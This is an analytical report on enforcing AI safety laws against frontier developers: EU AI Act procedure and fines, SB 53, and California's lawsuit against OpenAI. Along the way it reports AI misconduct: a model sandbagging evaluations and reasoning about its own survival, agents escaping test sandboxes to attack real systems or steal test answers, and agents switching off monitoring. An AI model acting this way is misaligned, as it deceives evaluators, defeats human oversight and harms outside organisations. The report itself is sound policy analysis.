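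The most difficult case is a model that behaves differently because it recognises a test. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, on questions about subjects such as biology. In some cases its written reasoning mentioned "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Apollo found low rates of covert deception overall, but even occasional sandbagging makes a reassuring result weaker evidence, because the regulator can't tell whether a model lacks an ability or is hiding it. The framework's solution is either to use a method that overcomes the sandbagging or to assume a cautious upper limit on the model's real ability.

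This problem usually helps a developer that is in violation, but it can also help one that is accused unfairly. Anthropic's models broke into real systems mostly because they misidentified the situation as an exercise. A developer could argue that its model attacked a test target only because it had correctly identified the target as fake. Neither side can settle this from the test score alone. Logs of the model's reasoning and records from ordinary use are better evidence, if the developer kept them.

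### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. The model was the first that the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model was that capable, but the model had passed all three of the company's cyber tests and OpenAI couldn't rule out that level of capability.

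A table in the framework lists the risks and required safeguards for each ability rated High. For High cyber ability, the safeguards column requires security controls and protection against misuse. It also requires safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment is a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. The safeguards entry has no further condition, but the risk column includes long-range autonomy as one. This is the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. "In conjunction with" it, a model's ability to get round OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring could undermine the company's control over all other risks.

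*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports both sides of The Midas Project's complaint under SB 53 that OpenAI had released the model without these misalignment safeguards. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks alone. It also argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

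OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only when a model had both High cyber ability and long-range autonomy. It had already said this in the system card, where it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in later versions. A spokesperson said that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests (tests of something related that is easier to measure) and that internal experts had confirmed this. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found no ambiguity.

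The Midas Project's reading fits the plain words better, because the safeguard requirement has no stated condition. OpenAI's reading isn't absurd, though. The column's heading, "risk-specific safeguard guidelines", suggests that each safeguard addresses a risk in the column beside it, and the only risk there that involves a misbehaving model depends on autonomy. The requirement's meaning was also in some doubt before anyone had a stake in it. Zach Stein-Perlman's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a summary from April 2025, listed misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment as a consequence of High cyber ability, but added the word "probably".

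Under the Midas Project's reading, an authority would not have needed to measure autonomy. OpenAI had accepted the High rating and acknowledged in the system card that its monitoring of internal use, which checked activity only afterwards, would not have been adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards. The authority would still have had to show that the internal deployment was large-scale, but it could have used company records to do so.

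Under OpenAI's reading, the authority would have had to prove that the model had long-range autonomy, but OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had neither robust tests nor a threshold for this. The available evidence was mixed. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, saw the model make progress on hard cyber tasks over tens of hours, and OpenAI itself wrote that its results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". However, the model had failed all of Irregular's scenarios. Full access to the weights would have produced more measurements, but it would not have settled the dispute, because there was no threshold for how much autonomy was enough.

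The complaint also assumed that SB 53 required OpenAI to follow the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic had avoided the question of which document was binding before the law took effect by publishing a separate compliance framework and keeping its older safety policy voluntary, as it explained at the time. OpenAI (2026) did something similar on 28 May by publishing the Frontier Governance Framework, which it identifies as its framework under SB 53. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

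This separation mattered within two months. After the Hugging Face break-in, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said that models which had worked alone for days clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were. Those models were newer than GPT-5.3-Codex, so the break-in does not show what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February. Other critics said the models had reached "Critical", the framework's top level, at which OpenAI had pledged to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*, reported that this also depended on the framework's wording. One route to Critical requires a model to develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and Johnston was unsure whether the flaws used against Hugging Face qualified.

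The Frontier Governance Framework defines its highest cyber tier in almost the same words but does not repeat the pledge to halt development. OpenAI did pause its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August and began work on a new version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). Smaller training work continued, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Even a court that held OpenAI to the pledge would therefore have had to decide what "halt further development" means.

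## Fines and market orders imposed by regulators

By early December 2026, the European Commission had not fined any provider of a general-purpose model or ordered one to take its model off the market. It had sent requests for information to more than 30 companies and was preparing formal proceedings against two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic. An EU case has several stages, and the Commission can end it at most of them without imposing a fine.

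### Requests for information

In an official FAQ, the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice. In these talks, staff from its AI Office and a provider discuss how the provider assesses and reduces risks. The office held them for a year before its enforcement powers began and planned to continue them afterwards. It keeps its formal powers for cases that talks do not resolve.

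The first of those powers is the request for information under Article 91 of the AI Act, which lets the Commission demand the documents that a provider must keep under Articles 53 and 55 and any other information it needs to check compliance. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, each request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission can send a request without suspecting a violation.

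The AI Office titled its first requests "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mätzler found the requests less simple than the title suggests. The title could also mislead a provider about whether it must answer. For some AI systems, which are products built on models, the office can choose between a simple request, which a company may leave unanswered, and a request by formal decision. For model providers, however, Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with any request under Article 91, so a provider that treated a "simple" request as optional would be taking a serious risk.

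### Dialogue, commitments and orders

If the answers leave doubts about compliance, the Commission can evaluate the model itself, using the access powers described in the previous section. Before it demands access, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue to learn about the provider's internal tests and safeguards. It may open another before it requests corrective measures under Article 93 (Christoph 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

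The second dialogue can end the case if the provider offers commitments that the Commission makes binding. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often offer remedies to end an investigation without a finding that they broke the law.

If a model escaped from a test environment, for example, the provider might promise to have staff outside the testing team approve every network connection and to keep all logs for a year. Once the promise was binding, the Commission could enforce it much more easily than the general duty in Article 55, because it would only have to compare the provider's conduct with the promise. But other developers would learn little about what Article 55 requires, since the Commission would never have decided whether the original conduct violated it.

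A settlement also gives the provider only limited certainty. Under the European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, the Commission can reopen closed proceedings if the provider breaks its commitments, if the measures don't work, or if the decision to close relied on misleading information. It can also reopen them if the model's systemic risks change significantly, as might happen if users discovered a dangerous ability that the provider's tests had missed.

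If the dialogue fails, the Commission can request measures under Article 93, from better safeguards to a recall. How much a recall achieves depends on how the provider distributes the model. A provider that runs the model on its own servers can cut off every user within minutes. If it has published the weights, it can remove them from download sites but cannot delete the copies that other people already have.

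### Urgent orders

An evaluation and two rounds of dialogue could take many months, but in urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. Article 5(3) of Regulation 2026/1755 allows this only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the Commission makes a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence supports one at first sight.

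Under the second condition, the urgent procedure depends on an infringement, even though Article 93 measures do not. The Commission therefore cannot use the procedure against a provider that has followed every rule, however dangerous the model. In practice, though, Article 55 is so broad that the Commission could probably allege that the provider had assessed the risk badly.

Regulation 2026/1755 sets no maximum length for an interim measure. The legal basis for such measures may also be open to challenge. The Commission adopted the regulation under Article 92(6) of the Act, which concerns the arrangements for evaluations, and Article 101(6), which requires "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for decisions on fines. A provider temporarily banned from the market could argue that the ban falls under neither article, and that only the EU's legislature could have created such a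 power. The Commission would reply that fines are useless if the damage occurs before it can impose them. That is a good reason to give the Commission this power, but it doesn't show that the Act does so.

### Formal proceedings and the right to reply

The Commission opens formal proceedings when it is considering a fine. The investigation can start earlier, because the Commission may request information, evaluate the model and ask for measures before opening proceedings. Opening proceedings does not establish a violation. If the Commission later finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the proceedings by a decision. If a downstream provider's complaint led to the proceedings, the Commission must let the provider comment before closing them.

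Once the Commission has sent its preliminary findings, the provider has at least 21 days to reply in writing, and the Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. The reply may not exceed 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence. A provider can ask for more time, and it would have a strong case if it had to repeat a large technical evaluation to contest it.

The provider can see the Commission's file only after receiving the preliminary findings. It gets every document that the findings mention, but with business secrets and other confidential information removed, because the file may contain material from a company that the model attacked, a business customer or a rival. The provider's outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the complete documents if the provider names them in advance and they agree not to share what they read.

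The engineers who built the model may therefore be unable to see the full logs from a victim's network, even though they might be best able to interpret them. The outside experts have one week to ask the Commission to give the provider a version with the secrets removed, or to give access to more people from outside the company. The Commission can grant either request only in exceptional cases, where the provider cannot defend itself properly without it.

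### How large the fine can be

The European Commission's text of Article 101 caps fines at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is the higher one for providers with a turnover above €500 million. A provider with a turnover of €200 million could therefore be fined up to €15 million, or 7.5% of its turnover, and one with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million. Christoph calculates that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion.

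In setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and the fine must be proportionate. Article 101 also refers to periodic penalty payments, which accumulate until a company complies, and Regulation 2026/1755 sets time limits for them. But Article 101 gives no rate for these payments and expressly grants only the power to impose fines, so the Commission would have a weak legal basis for charging a provider by the day.

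The same maximum applies to a provider that ignores a request for information, gives a misleading answer or refuses access to its model. Some commentary, such as Christoph's, wrongly puts the limit for failures to provide information or access at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. That limit comes from Article 99(5), which covers incorrect information about AI systems given to national authorities and to the bodies that certify products, according to the briefing on Mondaq. For the provider with €20 billion in turnover, the mistake would understate the maximum by €400 million.

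A high maximum fine for information failures makes sense because the Commission depends on the provider's own records. If the maximum were only 1%, a provider might save money by hiding a serious violation. Even if the maximums were equal, a provider that expected a large fine for the original violation might withhold information in the hope that the Commission would treat this as the less serious offence.

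### Court review and time limits

Article 101 gives the Court of Justice full control only over fines. If a provider challenges an order to withdraw a model, the EU courts can annul the order but cannot replace it with a milder one. The order also stays in force during the case unless the judges suspend it. A new model can replace an old one within a year, so the decision on suspension may matter more to the provider than a judgment several years later.

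The Commission has five years to fine a provider, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct was continuous or repeated, from when it stopped. Each request for information, request for model access, invitation to a structured dialogue or opening of proceedings restarts the five years. The maximum is ten years, plus any time during which the Commission's decision is before the Court of Justice.

If a provider broke a rule on a single day in July 2026, the Commission would have until July 2031 to fine it. A request for information in October 2026 would move that deadline to October 2031. Further steps could move it again, but not past July 2036 unless the case went to court. Once a fine is final, the Commission has five years to collect it, and steps to enforce payment restart that period.

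### What the code of practice is worth

Signing the voluntary Code of Practice does not protect a provider from an investigation or a fine. Article 55(2) of the AI Act allows a provider of a model with systemic risk to "rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity" for the duties that the standard covers, so the Commission must treat the provider as compliant unless the Commission can show otherwise.

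The Act does not give that presumption to providers that follow a code. Following the Code is an accepted way to prove compliance, but a provider must still show that it followed the Code properly. Companies that follow neither a code nor a standard can comply just as well, but they have to explain more, because they must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

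In its guidelines, the Commission promises signatories of the Code more trust and warns other companies to expect more requests for information and more detailed questions, according to Christoph. The Commission must also consider a provider's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine, but Article 101 does not specify whether they should raise or lower it. A company that had kept nearly all its commitments would ask for a reduction. If a company had publicly promised a safeguard and then omitted it, the promise might make the violation look worse.

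### The first requests

Sources differ on when the AI Office first used its new powers. Mätzler dates the first information requests to 24 August 2026. The briefing on Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had already received them.

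One set of requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety, security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to companies that had not published the training data summaries that the Act requires and had not taken part in the AI Office's informal talks. This second set supports the view that the office is more lenient with companies that cooperate early.

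Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that after the summer's break-ins, the AI Office judged the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily provided to be insufficient and sent formal requests. On 9 October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the Act's scientific panel that the AI Office was asking the most advanced developers about security, including whether their models ran in environments they could not escape.

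According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

Bloomberg, citing anonymous sources, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though it might wait until January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Some news reports in October had already described the Commission as "investigating" the two companies, which was true in the ordinary sense, but as of Bloomberg's report the Commission had not opened the proceedings that can lead to a fine.

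Regulators are unlikely to fine an AI developer soon. Christoph points to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, as the closest precedent. The European Commission opened its first case under that law within months of the rules taking effect for the largest platforms, but no early case led to a fine in its first year. At the same speed, an AI case opened in January 2027 would not lead to a fine before 2028.

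The AI Office also has limited capacity, with about 125 employees in total, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, thinks it needs far more. An EU official admitted anonymously that the EU might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because Europe depends on their technology. Several civil society groups responded to such doubts with an open letter urging EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

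### Whether the Act covers a model still in testing

OpenAI and Anthropic could both argue that their incidents fall outside the Act because they happened during tests. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on AI models before they are placed on the market. In September four members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, complained that this exemption left people in Europe unprotected from dangerous experiments, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*.

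The Commission disagrees with them. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it can enforce the law "starting from the testing phase" if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. Another Commission official, quoted in Italian by Punto Informatico, was slightly more cautious. The official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face.

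The wording of the exemption supports the Commission's critics. The exemption depends on whether the activity came before the model's release and does not mention the activity's effects. It does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, carried out to collect data. An agent's escape from a sandbox to steal test answers is unlikely to meet that definition.

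The Commission has better arguments than the one its officials have made in public. One is that the exemption applies only before a model's release, so it would not cover tests of a model the company was already selling in Europe. The Commission would have to establish which version of which model carried out each break-in and whether that version was on the market at the time. If only some of the models had been released, the exemption could cover part of an incident and leave the rest open to a fine.

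Parts of the Act also apply to models before release. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale or use. The duty to notify the Commission about a model that will reach 10²⁵ operations can arise long before the model is ready to sell. These rules would make little sense if conduct during development could never matter under the Act.

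Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission might make this kind of argument by treating the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. However, Article 55 binds the provider of a model, and a company does not become the provider of a particular model until it puts that model on the market. The Commission could reconcile the two rules by waiting for the release and then examining how the company handled risks during development. On that reading, the Act would cover an escape by a model that the company later put on the market, but not by one that it kept for internal use or abandoned.

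This would leave a significant gap, because a model that never goes on sale can attack a hospital in Europe just as easily as one that does. Other laws might still apply. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed to the EU's cybersecurity and data protection rules, but criticised the lack of AI liability rules. The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether the break-ins had affected organisations based in the EU, which suggests that it still hopes to rely on effects in the EU. The answer will matter to other developers too, such as Google, which disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

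### China and South Korea

Regulators in China and South Korea can also punish developers without first going to court, but their laws rely more on orders than on large fines.

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services offered to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, enforces them together with other government departments. Under Article 21, these authorities first apply the penalties in older laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. If none of those laws covers the violation, they can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the violation is serious.

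The measures do not set a fine of their own, so the maximum depends on which older law the company broke. The Cybersecurity Law, as amended from January 2026, allows fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for the most serious security failures. The Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover. A Chinese developer could therefore face a much larger fine for misusing personal data than for a safety failure that involved no personal data.

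South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and the Ministry of Science and ICT enforces it. The Act requires developers of systems trained with very large amounts of compute to assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. If the ministry finds a violation, it can order the company to stop or correct it. A company that breaches these safety duties can be fined only if it disobeys the order, and the Act's maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. An order to stop would threaten a large developer far more than the fine for ignoring it, if the ministry had another way to enforce the order.

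## Penalties through the courts in the United States

In the United States, a state attorney general has to sue to penalize an AI developer under the new safety laws, while regulators in Brussels, Beijing and Seoul can impose sanctions themselves.

### From subpoena to judgment

The attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, starts with an investigation, which requires only a suspicion. The office can then serve an investigative subpoena, which is a formal demand for documents or answers, not an accusation. California's subpoena to OpenAI did not mean that investigators had found a violation, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. If the company withholds material, the attorney general can ask a court to compel an answer, or sue using the evidence already collected.

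The lawsuit begins with a complaint, which sets out the facts as the state alleges them, the laws it says the company broke and the remedies it wants. The company will normally ask the judge to throw out claims that would fail even if the alleged facts were true. Any claims that survive go to discovery, when each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath. The case ends in a trial or, more often, a settlement.

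If the state wins, the court can impose a civil penalty. Some laws also allow an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. A company that disobeys an injunction can be held in contempt of court, which brings further punishment.

Discovery is very important in AI cases because the developer holds most of the evidence. SB 53 lets a developer redact trade secrets and security details from the documents it publishes, but requires the developer to keep the full text for five years. A state lawyer can therefore demand the missing passages long after publication.

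### The four grounds in SB 53

SB 53's penalty clause, California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, is only two sentences long. A large frontier developer is liable if it does any of the following:

- fails to publish a required document, or to send it to the state, in a form that meets the law's requirements
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about its catastrophic risks or its compliance with its safety framework
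- fails to report a critical safety incident
- fails to comply with its own safety framework

The first ground covers inadequate documents as well as missing ones, so a framework that skipped one of the ten required topics could lead to a penalty. It also covers the confidential summaries of risks from internal use that large developers must send to Cal OES, normally every three months.

The defence for reasonable statements made in good faith applies only to the second ground. If a developer misread its own framework, left out a safeguard and announced that it had complied, the defence might excuse the announcement but not the missing safeguard. OpenAI's reading of its framework in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute could have led to this kind of split outcome in court.

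A developer can also change its framework. SB 53 requires it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but does not forbid weakening a commitment as long as the framework still covers the required topics. A company that expects to miss a commitment could therefore remove it first. The attorney general would have to establish which version applied on the day of the alleged violation, and during those 30 days the published version might still be the old one.

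Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty, so customers and city prosecutors cannot bring a case that the office lacks the time or expertise to pursue. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" for this sort of work, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025).

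An earlier version of the bill set the maximum penalty at $10 million per violation, but lawmakers cut it to $1 million to address opponents' concerns, according to a California Legislature committee analysis from September 2025. They also dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030 and given the state another way to discover violations. They raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million and removed a provision that would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covers.

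### What counts as one violation

The maximum penalty under SB 53 depends on the number of violations, but the law does not define a violation. OpenAI has told California that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The maximum would be at least $80 million if a court found that each loss of control broke a promise in the company's framework, but $1 million if it found one continuing failure to monitor the tests.

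The number of violations should depend on which duty the developer breached. The duty to report applies to each incident, so five unreported incidents look like five violations. A missing transparency report looks like one violation, however long it stays missing, because the clause contains no daily penalty. Violations of the duty to follow a framework are harder to count, since a single bad decision about network access can affect thousands of test runs. A judge who counted many violations could still keep the total penalty down, because the amount for each violation depends on its severity.

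### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act also relies on lawsuits by the attorney general. From 1 January 2027, it allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The higher figure adds to the counting problem because the maximum also depends on which violations count as first. For 80 violations in a single case, the maximum would be $80 million if all of them counted as first violations because no court had ruled against the company before, or $238 million if only the earliest did.

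In Illinois, a case about a broken safety plan cannot arise before 2028, when SB 315 starts to require plans and yearly audits. The audits could make such a case much easier to bring, because the attorney general would have an auditor's list of material deviations. Bonta's office in California has to find deviations through complaints, subpoenas and news reports.

### California's investigation of OpenAI

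California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in in September 2026 and served the subpoena on 30 September. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), he said developers are responsible for preventing cyberattacks by their models during testing as well as after release. OpenAI therefore could not expect him to treat the tests as exempt research, as it may argue they are in Europe.

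The state alleges that OpenAI supplied public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed the office several times (Detrow and Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). Both accounts could be true, since a company can give several briefings without handing over its internal logs.

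Bonta sued on 16 November, 47 days after the subpoena. It was the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation (the company's nonprofit arm), OpenAI Group PBC (its business arm) and up to 100 others whom the state may name later.

### The two claims

California brings its first claim against OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that OpenAI misled the public by promising robust monitoring and secure sandboxes. It alleges that the company deliberately removed safeguards from experimental models, then ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

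Some of the evidence comes from OpenAI itself. After the break-in, it admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The state also alleges that the company never set up the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, which Bonta also cites, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The company's lawyers will probably reply that general assurances about safety are too vague to mislead anyone, or that they were true of the products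 customers used.

The second claim is public nuisance, which in California means something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. California courts have stretched nuisance law to cover dangerous products before. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), an appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. But that paint was in a great many houses, while OpenAI's agents have far fewer known victims, so this claim relies heavily on the risk of future attacks and seems the weaker of the two.

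### Why the case does not rest on SB 53

The complaint's first page does not cite SB 53, and the state requests a penalty of $2,500 per violation under the Unfair Competition Law. SB 53 could still support the case, because a business practice that violates another statute can count as "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law.

Bonta had practical reasons to prefer the older law. A Cal OES official had already said that the break-in fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, so a penalty for failing to report it was unlikely. Since May, OpenAI had also identified the Frontier Governance Framework, not the Preparedness Framework, as the document that binds it under SB 53. But a deception claim can rest on any public promise, including one in a document the company calls voluntary.

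The older law also offers more remedies. SB 53's penalty clause allows only monetary penalties. The state wants an injunction, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, and disgorgement (giving up profits from the misconduct). It also wants abatement, an order to remove the nuisance. A binding order would constrain OpenAI more than a promise would. By the state's account, the company paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and resumed on 1 October.

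### How much OpenAI might pay

The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so two defendants would together owe up to $5,000 per violation. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. The table applies that rate to three figures from the complaint.

| What the court might count | Number | Maximum for two defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Losses of control that OpenAI admitted | 80 | $400,000 |
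| Agents that attacked Hugging Face | about 700 | $3.5 million |
| Separate actions in the attack | about 17,600 | $88 million |

The first row is based on an admitted number of exactly 80, although the state puts it higher. It is also based on the assumption that every loss of control broke the law, which the state would have to prove. IBTimes UK points out that the company's admission does not amount to 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

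For the deception claim, a court would more naturally count misleading statements. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of surgical mesh. The trial judge had treated each misleading communication, such as a brochure or package leaflet, as a separate violation and imposed a $1,250 penalty for each. OpenAI published its promises on public websites, so the state would have to show how many people in California saw them or persuade the judge to count violations another way.

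### OpenAI's answer and what the suit could achieve

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that he pointed to a technical report, an independent report, stronger safeguards and notices to affected organisations. OpenAI also says it has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. In response, the state cites a June incident in which an agent got into an Australian government health statistics portal.

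Other companies' problems give OpenAI little defence and may even help the state. Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", and if every lab knew that agents could escape, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that nobody could have predicted the attack. OpenAI's work since July helps its case more, because a judge deciding on an injunction will want to know whether the danger continues.

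Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Detrow and Myrow that the case could produce a court order for better monitoring of agents. He also thought discovery could reveal more about what happened. A settlement before trial might keep much of that information secret. Bonta may value the information more than the penalty, since $88 million would be modest for OpenAI. No court had ruled on any of the claims by early December 2026.

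### Other lawsuits under general consumer law

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in. The case concerns ChatGPT's safety for its users, and the state seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, later asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless an outside party oversees it. If granted, the injunction would apply while the case is pending, much like the European Commission's interim measures, and would restrict OpenAI more severely than any penalty in SB 53.

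In October eight more states sued OpenAI over alleged harm to ChatGPT users. Those cases concern a product on sale, so they relate only loosely to technical safety requirements for testing.

Private groups can also sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, but they cannot collect its civil penalties. In November, four groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under the law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) sets out the case, which covers incidents at several developers, including a false report that an AI agent submitted to the Philadelphia police. Unlike the attorney general, the groups will have to show that they lost money or property because of the companies' conduct, and this requirement may end their case early.

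### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has opened an industry-wide investigation. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. The subpoenas covered safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and Anthropic warned that the investigation could force it to change the design of its models, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

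The FTC relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices, because it has no AI safety statute to enforce. Under the agency's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something likely to affect their choices. A false claim about the security of a test environment would therefore count as deceptive only if it were likely to affect the choices of people who buy or use the model. It might well affect a bank's choice of AI supplier, but probably not whether someone uses a chatbot for recipes.

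An unfair practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. It need not involve a misleading statement. The unfairness standard fits the break-ins better in one respect, because the victims had no say in how OpenAI or Anthropic ran their tests. Substantial injury is harder to show, since the known damage was limited, and the FTC would also have to connect an attack on a company's servers to consumer harm.

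Even if the FTC wins, it usually cannot collect a civil penalty for a first violation of Section 5. It obtains an order, often by agreement with the company, and can seek penalties if the company later violates that order.

Such orders can still be expensive, because the FTC has sometimes required companies to destroy their models. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete facial recognition models built with users' photos, after alleging that the company had misled users about the technology. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy algorithms derived from data collected from children without proper parental consent. The company also paid $1.5 million under a separate children's privacy law.

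In both cases the company had used improperly obtained data to build the model. The argument for deletion is weaker when a developer trains a model lawfully but tests it carelessly, because the developer did not gain the model through the violation. The 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is closer to this situation. The FTC alleged that the company had used facial recognition to look for shoplifters without properly testing its accuracy, and that staff had wrongly accused customers as a result. Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance and had to delete images and the algorithms developed from them. For a frontier developer, a comparable order might restrict certain tests or uses until the company had fixed its safeguards.

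### The Schatz-Warner bill

Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September 2026. The bill would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to evaluate AI risks and set enforceable standards, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). Civil penalties could reach $250,000 per violation per day.

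A daily penalty would partly settle how to count violations, which SB 53 leaves unclear. The penalty for a single violation would exceed California's $1 million maximum on the fifth day and could reach $15 million after 60 days. This would give a developer a reason to fix a fault quickly, while under SB 53 an extra month may cost it nothing. The two sides could still dispute when the violation began, and a company with poor monitoring might not know.

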